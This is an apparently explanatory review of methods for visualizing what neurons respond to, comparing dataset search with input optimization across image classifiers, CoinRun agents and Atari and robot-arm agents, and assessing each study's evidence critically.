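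In this test, correlated features should make dataset examples less helpful. If the nine top examples all show mowers on grass, a participant can't tell from them whether covering the mower or covering the grass will lower the neuron's activation more. An image optimized from noise is supposed to contain only what drives the neuron, so participants who have seen such images should do better.

The experiment involved 323 online workers, and the main results come from five groups of 50, each with a different kind of reference image:

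- no images at all
- nine optimized images
- nine top photographs
- five photographs and four optimized images
- nine photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most

The group without references was right 60% of the time. The group with optimized images reached 67%, and the remaining groups were between 66% and 67%. By the formula above, seeing any kind of reference raised the share of known answers from 20% to about 34%. Two of the researchers, who understood the task thoroughly, also took the test and beat the online participants by only 1 to 6 percentage points.

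Common sense accounts for much of those modest scores. A rule that ignores the channel and always picks the copy whose main object is less covered was right 63% of the time. Picking the copy whose covered region had less contrast, such as a patch of blue sky, was also right 63% of the time.

The claimed advantage of optimization, that it isolates causes, didn't show up in the one test designed to find it. The mixed group saw both kinds of image side by side, which is common practice, but this brought no measurable benefit. The experiment had limits, however. A square of fixed size may cover the mower together with a good deal of lawn, and the task was easier when the two copies differed more in activation, which suggests that in many trials their activations were too similar to tell apart. With margins of error of 3 to 5 points, a small advantage for either method could have gone unnoticed.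 The result does rule out a large advantage, at least for this recipe and this network.

Some of the early failure was probably due to the particular images used rather than to optimization itself. In later tests by Fel and colleagues, MACO images helped people more than images from the older optimization procedure did, and the photographs that Hamblin and colleagues optimized had a slight advantage over a single top example.

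*Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports human prediction tests on nine image networks. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the neurons easier to interpret, and none of the modern networks did better than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old by then.

By 2026, language models had begun to replace the human participants. In Gu and colleagues' bird test, which is similar to the one from 2020, real photographs with low activations helped GPT-5.6-Terra much more than edited pictures did. Both the human and automated results suggest that a good set of real examples is hard to improve on for predicting how a neuron responds to ordinary images.

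### How close the evidence stays to real data

Unlike both groups of experiments, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats closeness to real data as a quantity. Its theory puts dataset search and optimization in the same framework.

They start from the idea that an explanation of a neuron is a whole collection of images, in which some kinds are more common than others. Let *p(x)* be the probability of meeting the image *x* in natural data, *q(x)* its probability in the collection that we show as an explanation, and *s(x)* the activation it produces. The collection should have high activations but otherwise resemble natural data as closely as possible. The standard measure of how far *q* departs from *p* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

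$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log_2\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Suppose we insist that every image in the collection has an activation above some threshold *m*. The closest such collection to the data is the data itself with everything below the threshold thrown away:

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{P(s > m)} \ \text{ if } s(x) > m, \qquad q(x) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

*P(s > m)* is the share of natural images above the threshold, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. When dataset search keeps the top *K* images, it in effect sets the threshold just below the *K*th activation.

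Zhou and colleagues propose a softer requirement, that only the average activation has to reach *m*. They prove that the closest collection is then

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

The number *β*, which is zero or greater, sets how strongly the collection favours high activations, and *Z* again makes the probabilities add up to 1. At *β* = 0 we get ordinary data. As *β* grows, strongly activating images become more common, but no image drops out. Statisticians call this an exponentially tilted distribution.

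In an invented example, a neuron outputs 2 for game frames with a coin, 1 for frames with a saw and 0 for everything else. A cut-off that keeps only frames with an activation above zero gives an average activation of 1.1. Tilting gives the same average when *e<sup>β</sup>* is 11, so *β* is about 2.4.

| Frame | Activation | Share of the data | After the cut-off | After tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
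| Coin | 2 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| Saw | 1 | 9% | 90% | 32% |
| Neither | 0 | 90% | 0% | 29% |

The tilted collection is 2.2 bits from the data, compared with 3.3 bits for the cut-off collection. It also shows many more coins, although both collections have the same average activation. However, almost a third of its frames don't activate the neuron. If the activations are printed next to them, these frames provide the kind of contrast that helped GPT-5.6-Terra, but otherwise they would confuse anybody looking for a common theme.

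Optimization is an extreme case of this scheme. Maximizing the activation minus a penalty, *s(x) − λR(x)*, finds the single most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp[*s(x) − λR(x)*]. The regularizer *R* replaces *p*, so any mismatch between *R* and real images appears in the optimized image.

Another problem would remain even with a perfect regularizer, because the most probable item in a distribution can be nothing like a typical one. If a bent penny lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of a thousand tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see that sequence. A typical sequence has about 600 heads. Because an image has so many pixels, the peak that the ascent climbs can be just as unrepresentative.

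### Testing the compromise

Zhou and colleagues first checked the theory on a toy problem in which an "image" is a point on a plane. The data form four round clusters, and the activation depends only on a point's direction from the centre, rising from 0 to 8. They matched the cut-off and tilted collections to have the same average activation. Then they measured each collection's distance from the data as total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of points, which ranges from 0 to 1. They also measured how much each collection changed when they raised the required average by 0.08.

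| Average activation | Distance from data: cut-off | Distance from data: tilted | Change: cut-off | Change: tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.203 | 0.150 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.418 | 0.314 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.620 | 0.510 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

The tilted collection stays closer to the data and changes more smoothly. The closeness is expected, since the theory defines the tilted collection as the nearest one with that average (by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which usually agrees with the distance measured here). The smoothness is more informative. Images just above a threshold are the most numerous, so a small change in the threshold can replace much of what the researcher sees.

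Optimization did badly on the same toy problem, but the setup gave it little chance of doing well. The regularizer was a point's vertical coordinate, so the ascent favored moving up the plane, whether or not there were any data there. A regularizer related to the four clusters would have made the test fairer.

Nobody knows *p* for real images, so the method replaces it with a diffusion model, a generator of the same kind as Stable Diffusion. At each step of the noise removal, the method predicts the finished image, computes how to change that prediction to raise the activation, and adjusts the image slightly accordingly. Zhou and colleagues applied this to sparse-dictionary directions in DINOv3 and compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which optimizes a text prompt for an image generator. They tuned all three to reach about the same activation as the top four photographs, so that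 none could win just by activating the direction more.

Four people and two language models then looked at four images at a time for each of 100 directions and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a concept. They did not know which method had made the images.

| Raters | MACO | DiffExplainer | Tilted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people, reported average | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
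| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

Every rater scored tilted sampling highest, but the human raters disagreed about the margin. One gave it 2.90 against 2.77 for MACO, and another gave it 3.57 against 1.02. The individual scores average 2.88 for tilted sampling and 2.02 and 1.79 for the other two methods, which doesn't quite match the reported figures and reverses the order of those two methods.

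The more serious gap is that nobody rated the top photographs. The paper shows them for comparison and uses them to set the target activation, but without ratings for them we can't tell whether tilted sampling improves on dataset search. The raters also judged whether the pictures showed a clear concept, not whether the direction responds to that concept, so four crisp pictures of tennis balls would score well even for a direction that responds to the colour of the court. The prediction task from 2020 would have been a better test.

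Image quality scores are even weaker evidence. When the researchers swapped in a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces, its images scored lower on one quality measure (0.479 against 0.579) and about the same on the other. Both scores were still above MACO's. A generator trained only on faces can hardly show accurately what 100 random directions encode, so these measures mostly reflect how much the images look like decent photographs. Zhou and colleagues accept that their explanations depend on the generator, and that a preference for natural-looking images may hide evidence that looks unnatural but is important to how the network works.

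The practical method also departs from the theory. Exact sampling from the tilted distribution would require a correction at every step that nobody can compute, so the method uses the prediction of the finished image instead. To avoid extreme images, the program also stops pushing once the activation passes a preset cap, which the formula doesn't include. The requirement of a high average activation, which leads to *e<sup>βs</sup>*, is itself a choice. Requiring a high average of the squared activation would lead to a different collection from the same neuron and data.

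One example from the study does support looking beyond the extremes. For a direction related to tennis, samples at lower activations showed green courts and white lines, often with no ball. Samples at higher activations nearly always showed a ball, and their surroundings varied more.

A researcher could apply the same idea without a generator by drawing images from the dataset with weights proportional to *e<sup>βs</sup>*. In the invented example, each coin frame would be 121 times as likely to be drawn as an empty one, and each saw frame 11 times as likely. Zhou and colleagues point out that with a limited dataset and a large *β*, a few images take nearly all the weight. At the same *β* as in the example, a frame whose activation is 3 higher than another's gets 1,331 times the weight, so the draw soon turns back into a list of top examples. A smaller *β* avoids this and adds almost no computing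 time once the dataset search has run. Zhou and colleagues report that the search takes 4,252 seconds per direction on one graphics processor, compared with 96 for tilted sampling and 48 for MACO, but a single pass through the photographs can record all 100 directions in the study, which works out to about 43 seconds each.

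## What did the two methods find in a network trained to play CoinRun?

In 2020, five researchers tried both methods on a network that had learned to play CoinRun. Dataset search found directions that respond to coins, buzzsaws and the ends of platforms. Input optimization produced only blurs of colour beyond the first layer. These optimized images were no help, whereas with image classifiers they had usually been somewhat less helpful than real ones.

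### The game and the network

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they haven't trained on. In each level, a character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with buzzsaws, moving enemies and chasms of lava in between. The level ends when the character hits an obstacle, collects the coin or reaches 1,000 time steps. Only the coin brings a reward. A program builds each level from one of more than four billion numbers, called seeds, so an agent can train on a new level every time.

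The 2020 network receives one frame at a time, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and keeps no memory of earlier frames. A single frame doesn't show how fast the character is moving, so the game paints its velocity as two small squares in the top left corner. The left square is white when the character moves right at full speed and black when it moves left at full speed. The right square shows vertical movement in the same way.

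The network has five convolutional layers:

| Layer | Filter size | Channels | Receptive field of a central neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 7 by 7 | 16 | 7 by 7 pixels |
| 2a | 5 by 5 | 32 | 16 by 16 pixels |
| 2b | 5 by 5 | 32 | 24 by 24 pixels |
| 3a | 5 by 5 | 32 | 42 by 42 pixels |
| 4a | 5 by 5 | 32 | the whole frame |

The receptive fields grow quickly because a pooling step after every layer except 2a merges each two-by-two block of neurons into one. Three more layers combine information from all positions and produce ten outputs. Nine outputs determine the policy, one for each action, and the tenth is the value function. Since the coin is the only reward, the value function in effect estimates the probability of reaching it, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step.

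The team trained the network for about 2 billion time steps, roughly eight times as many as Cobbe and colleagues had used. The trained network failed about one level in 200.

The team had also designed the network to be easy to interpret. They started from a standard architecture and cut the convolutional layers from 12 to 5, which concentrated the responses to objects in a single layer. They also changed the pooling so that each step covers separate blocks, which avoids a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and takes the square root of the sum of squares instead of the maximum, which makes the gradient smoother. Input optimization should therefore have had a better chance of working on this network than on most others that play games.

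### Choosing the directions

The team sampled a few thousand frames from the agent's play, spaced far enough apart to avoid near-duplicates, and ran them through the network. They then used an algorithm to choose directions instead of searching for the top examples of each channel.

The algorithm, non-negative matrix factorization, starts from a table with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. It looks for a short list of directions that can be added together to reproduce every row. An invented example with four positions and three channels shows how this works:

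$$\begin{pmatrix}6&3&0\\0&2&6\\4&3&3\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\\2&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the left-hand matrix are the activations for a patch with a coin, a patch with a wall, a patch with both, and a patch of empty sky. The last matrix contains two directions, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), and the middle matrix gives the amount of each direction in each patch. The coin patch is 3 × (2, 1, 0) = (6, 3, 0), and the patch with both is 2 × (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 3) = (4, 3, 3). The middle channel responds to both coins and walls, so its top examples would be confusing, but each direction corresponds to one object.

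The algorithm receives only the activations *V* and the number of directions to find. It adjusts the amounts *W* and the directions *H* to make the error as small as possible:

$$\min_{W,\,H}\sum_{i,j}\big(V_{ij}-(WH)_{ij}\big)^2\quad\text{with}\quad W\ge 0,\; H\ge 0$$

Because negative numbers aren't allowed, directions can only add to one another. If they could also subtract, the algorithm could describe a coin as a wall minus something else, which would be hard for a person to interpret. With thousands of frames and few directions, the product only approximates the activations, and the algorithm may reach a different solution if it starts from a different guess.

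The team then used ordinary dataset search. For each direction, they picked the frames and positions with the largest amounts of it, limited how many examples could come from any one position, and displayed the patch of the frame around each example.

Most of the directions consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the factorization mainly picked out some of layer 2b's 32 channels. This suggests that training had lined up many features with single channels. The labels therefore provide little evidence of how well factorization separates features that are spread across channels. Researchers have continued to use factorization for that purpose. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* applies a variant that allows some negative numbers to three families of language models, and reports that its directions steer the models' behaviour better than those from sparse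 dictionaries.

### Sixteen labels

The team published top patches for 16 directions in layer 2b and labelled them by hand:

| Subject | Labels |
|---|---|
| Walls and steps | short left-facing wall; long left-facing wall; step |
| Platforms | left end (two directions); right end (two directions) |
| Boxes | left edge; top left corner |
| Coins and hazards | coin; buzzsaw |
| More than one thing | buzzsaw or platform; character or enemy moving right; speed squares or left edge of screen; top or right edge of screen; left end of platform or bottom or right of screen |

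Dataset search gave a good result. Eleven labels each name a single thing, and most of these are things a player has to deal with. A player running right, for example, needs to know where a platform ends and how high the next wall is.

The other five labels show where the method had difficulty. The team put a question mark after the last one, which joins platforms with the edge of the screen. "Character or enemy moving right" may describe a single pattern, but a buzzsaw and a platform have little in common. One of the researchers later pointed out that all the top patches for a direction with the buzzsaw-and-platform label contain buzzsaws, although the direction often responds to platforms without any. Someone who relied on the top patches would have called it a buzzsaw detector, but the researchers had also watched its activity during whole games. Paulo and colleagues measured the same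 weakness in language models.

The duplicate labels are also a little unsatisfying. Two directions are labeled "left end of platform", and they presumably respond to different platforms or surroundings, but we can't tell which from the labels. The team acknowledged that a few patches with limited context may not show everything a direction responds to. They also didn't run a prediction test, as Borowski and colleagues did on InceptionV1, so we don't know how well a person who had seen the patches could guess which new frames would activate each direction.

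Lava and enemies moving left are both dangerous, but neither appears in the list, possibly because the factorization selects directions that account for a lot of activation, whether or not the rest of the network uses it much. When the team instead factorized attributions, which estimate each activation's effect on the value function, a list of only four directions included enemies moving left.

### Searching one position at a time

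CoinRun frames have a fixed layout, unlike most photographs, where an object can appear almost anywhere. The character is always in the centre and the speed squares are always in the top left corner. A direction can therefore respond to one thing in the corner and to something unrelated everywhere else.

To check for this, the team took each position in turn and searched all the frames for the one that activated the direction most there. They limited how often they reused a frame. They then arranged the selected patches in the layout of a frame and made those with weak activations transparent.

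For the coin direction, the right half of the resulting picture shows coins. But patches with a white square appear in the top left corner, so the direction also responds strongly when the character is running right at full speed. The ordinary search had led only to the label "coin". Its limit on examples per position didn't help, probably because coins appear at so many positions that they can fill the display anyway.

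The two meanings probably don't harm the network. All the neurons in a channel share a filter, but the later layers receive the activation from each position separately. Coins never appear in the corner, so these layers can treat activity there as speed and activity elsewhere as a coin. Cars and dogs can share neurons in InceptionV1 for a similar reason.

Most of the left half of the picture is transparent. The character is always in the centre and the coin is at the end of the level, so no recorded frame has a coin on the left. The same filter is applied at every position, so a coin on the left would activate the direction about as strongly as one on the right. But the later layers never received that combination in training, and the search can't show how they would respond to it. This matters for agents that run past a coin in an unusual place.

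In 2021, another group repeated the factorization and search on recordings of a modified game in which the coin could be anywhere. Several directions had coins among their top patches, sometimes with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none seemed to respond to coins regardless of their surroundings. The original coin direction may therefore have depended on the wall at the end of the level.

However, two other things had changed. One of the 2020 researchers pointed out that the modified game was based on a newer version of CoinRun without the speed squares, so the frames were more unusual than the group had realized. The group had also used the new recordings to choose the directions, so the directions were different too. Testing whether the old coin direction depends on its surroundings would require keeping it fixed and measuring its activation on the new frames. Even without that test, the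 results show that the directions found by factorization depend on the recordings used, as the top examples do.

### Clouds of colour

For input optimization, the team started from random noise and adjusted it to activate a neuron at the centre of a channel's grid. They did the same for InceptionV1 as a comparison. The two networks' images were of similar quality in the first layer, which only matches the frame against small filters. In the middle layers, InceptionV1 still produced detailed images, but the CoinRun network produced only featureless clouds of colour.

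The team then tried most of the fixes available in 2020. They had made the first images with random shifts between optimization steps, of up to 8 pixels for layer 2b, and neither larger nor smaller shifts improved the images. Rotating and rescaling the frame made less sense than it does for photographs, because the game's view never tilts or zooms.

The clouds tended to contain extreme colours, such as pure magenta or cyan, towards the middle. A penalty on the first layer's activations shrank the area with these colours but didn't bring out any shapes.

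Changing the target didn't help either. The team optimized for directions from the factorization, in case single channels were the wrong unit. They also tried what they call caricatures, where the optimization aims to reproduce and exaggerate the whole pattern of activations from a reference image. With *h(x)* for a layer's activations on the image *x*, and *x*ᵣ for the reference image, the quantity to maximize is

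$$h(x)\cdot h(x_r)=\sum_i h_i(x)\,h_i(x_r)$$

Caricatures are often among the easiest optimized images to get right, so their failure suggests that the choice of neuron wasn't the only problem.

Finally, the team retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated sprites, the small pictures used to draw the game's objects. They also added noise to the frames, both pixel by pixel and in larger patches, and briefly tried adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs designed to fool it. None of these changes to training noticeably improved the images.

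### Why optimization may have failed

The team think the clouds appear because CoinRun requires very little visual ability. An ImageNet classifier has to recognize a dog in any pose and light, but a CoinRun coin always looks much the same, so a network can find it by checking for a few yellow pixels in a certain arrangement. This works on game frames, where hardly anything else has those pixels, but training doesn't control how the network responds to the other images that input optimization can produce.

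Two mistakes the team found in the agent's play fit this explanation. In one frame, the value function rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching character, grey-blue against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. Both errors lasted a single time step and didn't affect the agent's actions. They suggest that a rough match in colour and shape is sometimes enough, even on frames from the game itself.

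The layer-by-layer comparison by Geirhos and colleagues also makes the explanation more plausible. InceptionV1 was trained on varied photographs, yet it processes optimized images very differently from real ones. A network trained on only a few sprites would probably show an even larger difference. Geirhos and colleagues suggest using their comparison as a sanity check on optimized images. It would be easy to run on the CoinRun network, but nobody seems to have done so.

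Still, the team didn't test the explanation directly. One test would be to erase all but a few of a coin's pixels and see whether the coin direction still responds. Another would be to train the same small network to classify photographs. If optimization still produced clouds, the cause would be the architecture rather than the game.

If a lack of visual variety causes the clouds, retraining with random sprites should have made them clearer, but it didn't. The team answers that variety has to be judged by what the task requires, and that simple shortcuts may be enough to solve the game even when the sprites change. That may well be right, but it makes the explanation harder to refute, because one can always say that a failed attempt used the wrong kind of variety.

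More recent methods might do better. MACO would keep each wave at the average strength it has in real game frames, which should prevent large areas of pure magenta. Tilted sampling would need a generator trained on CoinRun frames, which are easy to produce in any number. Neither method existed in 2020, and nobody seems to have published results from either for this network.

### No ascent from a game frame

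The team describe starting their optimization from random noise and don't report starting from a top example. Caricatures come closest, but they use a reference image as the target of the optimization, not as its starting point. The combined procedure therefore remains untested on this network. The clouds show only that optimization from noise fails here, not that all optimization fails.

Starting from a frame with a coin would avoid one of the problems with starting from noise, because the network's shortcuts work on such frames. A small optimization step might then strengthen only the pixels that the coin direction depends on. If the team's explanation is right, the difference image would show a few yellow pixels rather than a whole coin, which would be useful evidence for it.

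But the early-layer penalty that Hamblin and colleagues use to stay close to the starting photograph may not work in the CoinRun network. Its early layers seem to respond mostly to memorized combinations of colours. A pattern that the game never draws might barely affect those layers, in which case the penalty wouldn't prevent it.

### The diversity hypothesis

All 16 labels come from layer 2b. The team had much more trouble finding interpretable directions in the other layers. Lower layers seem to detect mostly particular colour combinations, while directions in higher layers mix several objects in ways that are hard to decipher.

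The team noticed that layer 2b matches the part of the game that varies most. CoinRun rearranges its walls, boxes and enemies in every level, but it draws them with the same few sprites and never changes its rules. The team therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis: features at a given level of abstraction tend to be interpretable if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level.

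The "only if" part assumes that people can interpret a feature only if it is fairly general. An agent that sees the same 100 levels over and over can memorize that a certain cloud means the coin is 40 steps away, so it has no reason to develop a general coin detector. The team accept that the "if" part is weaker, because a network won't learn a feature irrelevant to its task, however much that feature varies. They still expect it to hold in most cases, because a lack of diversity is usually what stops a network from generalizing.

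The match between layer 2b and the arrangement of objects is suggestive, but the team's design helped produce it. When the network had 12 convolutional layers, the responses to objects were spread over several layers and mixed with less interpretable ones. The size of the receptive field may also matter. Receptive fields in layer 2b are 24 by 24 pixels, which is probably enough to cover an object and a little of its surroundings, while those in layer 3a are 42 by 42 pixels and would often contain several objects.

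### From 100 levels to 100,000

To test the hypothesis, the team trained networks on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, two networks for each number of levels. Their tool selected eight features from each network, this time using attribution. Two researchers independently judged how interpretable the features were, without being told the number of levels. They considered whether each feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value function made sense. The table gives each researcher's score as a percentage of the eight features, along with the share of unseen levels that the networks completed, averaged over the two networks.

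| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Network A, rater 1 | Network A, rater 2 | Network B, rater 1 | Network B, rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 53% | 9% | 15% | 4% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 23% | 9% | 14% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 11% | 10% | 15% | 21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 45% | 26% | 24% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 90% | 56% | 54% | 73% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 75% | 90% | 90% | 84% |
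| 100,000 | 99.3% | 91% | 70% | 96% | 78% |

Every network completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, so the low completion rates on unseen levels come from memorization. Interpretability scores are at most 23% for networks trained on 300 or 1,000 levels and at least 70% for those trained on 30,000 or more.

The raters often disagreed, by 17 percentage points on average. For the same eight features of one network trained on 100 levels, one rater gave credit for the equivalent of 4.2 features and the other for 0.7. Disagreements this large make small differences in the table meaningless, but they can't explain the overall trend.

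Interpretability also doesn't follow generalization very closely. When the number of training levels increases from 100 to 1,000, the share of unseen levels completed rises by 11 points, but the average interpretability score falls from 20% to 14%. From 10,000 to 30,000 training levels, the share completed rises by about one point, while the average interpretability score rises from 68% to 85%. With two networks of each kind and such noisy ratings, this mismatch could be due to chance. If it isn't, performance on new levels is a poor guide to how interpretable a network is.

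The team acknowledges two flaws. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, because a network that has memorized its levels produces a smoother value function. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which can exaggerate it. The team calls the results mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

The raters' criteria for interpretability are a further problem. One reason they could mark a feature down was that it focused on background objects, which shouldn't affect the agent's chances. But a network that has memorized 100 levels may use the background to work out how far away the coin is. If a feature responds to one background object and raises the value function because that object stands near the end of a level, the feature is understandable, but raters would still mark it down for not making sense. The scores therefore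 partly measure whether the network relies on things that should matter in the game, which is close to measuring generalization. A better test would be to show people a feature's top examples and have them predict its activation on new frames.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of level diversity from that of repetition. According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, which announced the original game, an agent with an unlimited supply of levels played about 2 million of them in training. With the same number of plays, an agent with only 100 levels would play each about 20,000 times, and one with 16,000 would play each about 125 times. The announcement gives the number of plays per level as "thousands to millions", but its own figures don't support that for the larger sets. Stopping the training on 100 levels much earlier would show whether the repetition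 matters.

### Has anyone confirmed it?

There is good evidence that agents need many levels to generalize. In their original study, Cobbe and colleagues found substantial overfitting below 4,000 training levels and some even at 16,000. With a fixed set of 500 levels, several other changes improved performance on new ones, including covering parts of the frame with coloured rectangles and sometimes replacing the agent's action with a random one. If interpretability follows from generalization, these changes should also make features easier to interpret. One could test this hypothesis easily by comparing networks trained on the same levels with and without these changes.

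*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the evidence to other games. Its agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels and became competent at the first several in most games. Testing them on levels in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general. These results measure how well the agents play and don't establish whether diverse training makes their neurons interpretable.

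There is little later evidence on that question. Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained five kinds of agent on ten CoinRun levels for a million steps each and made heat maps of the parts of the frame that influenced them. For one agent, which received an extra reward for reaching situations it couldn't predict, the maps gradually focused on platform edges and things to collect. This seems to conflict with the hypothesis, since ten levels provide very little diversity, but the heat maps show where in a frame an agent is sensitive, not what any single neuron responds to. Pandev also didn't vary the number of levels, so the study can't show what effect more levels would have had.

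In a less direct comparison, the 2023 human prediction tests on nine image networks, larger training sets didn't make neurons easier to interpret. This isn't a clear counterexample, because even the smallest of those sets was far more varied than CoinRun, and the benefit of diversity may level off, as the CoinRun scores seem to at about 30,000 levels. The 2020 team also wondered whether very large networks might develop interpretable features without diverse training, which would undermine the "only if" part of the hypothesis. Nobody seems to have tested this or repeated the 100-to-100,000-level experiment in another game.

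## Do other reinforcement-learning networks show the same strengths and limits?

Other reinforcement-learning networks mostly show the same strengths and limits. In Atari games, as in CoinRun, searching recorded play showed clearly what several neurons respond to, while images optimized from noise were much harder to read. The CoinRun clouds are an extreme case, though, since some optimized images for Atari and robot-arm networks showed recognizable things. Agents with a memory cause problems for both methods.

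Few researchers have tried either method on reinforcement-learning agents. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) provides trained agents for 55 Atari games, with software for both dataset search and input optimization. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) looks for flaws in Atari agents and in an agent that drives a simulated car. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) examines simulated robot arms that reach for a red ball. Lee Sharkey and others later returned to CoinRun to study an agent that has a memory. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) studies agents whose input is a short list of numbers.

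| Agents | Input | Network | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 2018 | Last four frames, in grey | Three convolutional layers | Search; optimization from noise | Clear patches; some readable images |
| Atari and a simulated car, 2019 | Game frames; four or eight road images | Several kinds, outputs only | Optimization from noise; optimization through a generator | Meaningless images from noise; readable scenes from the generator |
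| Robot arms, 2019 | One colour image, sometimes joint positions | Two convolutional layers and a memory | Optimization from noise | Edges and red shapes; one misleading black image |
| CoinRun, 2021 or later | Sequences of frames | Network with a memory | Optimization through a learned simulator | Most single neurons unclear |
| Lunar Lander and Blackjack, 2025 | Eight or three numbers | Three layers of 64 neurons | Matching neurons to logical formulas | Close matches in small networks |

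### What recorded play shows

Such and colleagues began with software that plays a video of the game next to the activations of every neuron. When an agent trained with Ape-X, a descendant of the deep Q-network, played Seaquest, one channel in the third convolutional layer was active wherever the submarine was.

The researchers then used dataset search as a check, ranking the recorded observations by the channel's strongest activation in each. The top patches contained the submarine, which confirms what they had seen in the video. Fish and divers might still activate the channel weakly.

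The researchers found no such channel in agents trained by two evolutionary methods, which change a network's weights at random and keep the versions that score well. Activity in those networks seemed spread over many neurons. The training method may be responsible, but these agents also played differently. They dived to the bottom and shot fish until the air ran out, so their recordings contain less variety to search.

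In another Seaquest agent, trained with an algorithm called Rainbow, dataset search showed what two first-layer filters respond to. One always peaked at the same place in the frame, so later layers may use it as a landmark. The other responded to blinking objects. The submarine can blink before it runs out of air, and the air gauge blinks when air is low. The filter can detect blinking only because each observation contains four frames. A person who sees only one frame can't tell that anything blinks, so top examples from such a network should include all the frames in the observation.

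### From noise, again

For input optimization, Such and colleagues started from four frames of random noise and shifted them by a few pixels between steps. For some images they added a total-variation penalty and another that pushes unneeded pixels to zero, and they tuned the settings by hand.

The first layer contained edge detectors, but results in the third layer of the Rainbow agent were mixed. For one neuron, the optimized frames contained objects that blinked from frame to frame, and the top patches from the dataset search identified the object as a blinking submarine about to run out of air. The optimized picture for another neuron made no sense alone, but the dataset search showed that the neuron responds most when the submarine nears the surface. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, the picture for one of three Rainbow neurons seemed to show the lanes. The researchers displayed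 the first three or four neurons of a layer rather than the best ones, which makes this modest success more believable.

Rupprecht and colleagues reported that input optimization failed completely on a deep Q-network. They tried total variation, blurring, random shifts, rotations and rescaling, but every image ended up far from anything in the game. They suggested that the network's features are too simple to rebuild a frame from, and the CoinRun team suggested much the same a year later. They also wrote that they could find no earlier attempt to optimize inputs for such agents, so they seem to have missed the Atari work from the year before.

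The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Rupprecht and colleagues optimized for the agent's outputs and wanted images that look like game frames. Such and colleagues had most of their success with neurons inside the network, and they counted fragments as success. The only case both studies cover is the outputs of a deep Q-network, and neither got a readable image there.

Dai and colleagues published their optimization procedure in full. The starting image *x* is random noise with values between 0 and 1. At each step, the program randomly rescales and shifts the image and blurs it slightly, which gives *x*′. It then computes the channel's average activation *a* and moves the image a fixed distance uphill:

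$$x \leftarrow \text{clip}\!\left(x' + 0.1\,\frac{\nabla a(x')}{\lVert \nabla a(x')\rVert}\right)$$

Dividing the gradient ∇*a* by its own length makes every step equally long, however weakly the channel responds. The program stops after 20 steps.

Half of the training setups used domain randomization, in which the colours and textures of everything except the target change at every time step. First-layer images for those agents showed sharper edges, and second-layer images showed something like the red target against blue-green. Randomizing the sprites in CoinRun did not improve the images in this way. However, the robot networks have only two convolutional layers, and the first layer gave good images in CoinRun too, so the difference may come from depth rather than the kind of randomization.

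Behaviour tests support what some of these pictures suggest. Agents trained without randomization to control the Fetch robot had many plain red filters in the second layer, which suggests that they look for redness rather than a ball. Adding a blue ball to the scene hardly affected them, but a red cube lowered their success from 100% to 78% if they relied on the camera alone, and to 24% if they also received joint positions.

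An optimized image can be almost blank even when the agent uses the filter. In an agent that controlled the other robot, Jaco, the image for one first-layer filter was almost black, but when the researchers set the filter's output to zero, the agent's success rate fell from 81% to 72%. That is a loss of about 11 targets out of 125 in a single agent, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the test used ordinary or noisy images.

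The published settings suggest that the black image wasn't the input that most activates the filter. A camera image of 64 by 64 pixels with three colours has 12,288 values. Turning it from medium grey to black lowers each value by 0.5, which is a distance of 0.5 × √12,288, or about 55, but twenty steps of 0.1 can cover a distance of at most 2. Blurring noise gives grey, so the black must have another source, perhaps the way the researchers rescaled the image for display. Or the filter may have output zero everywhere on the noise, which would make the gradient zero. The program would then divide zero by zero, and some software displays the result as black.

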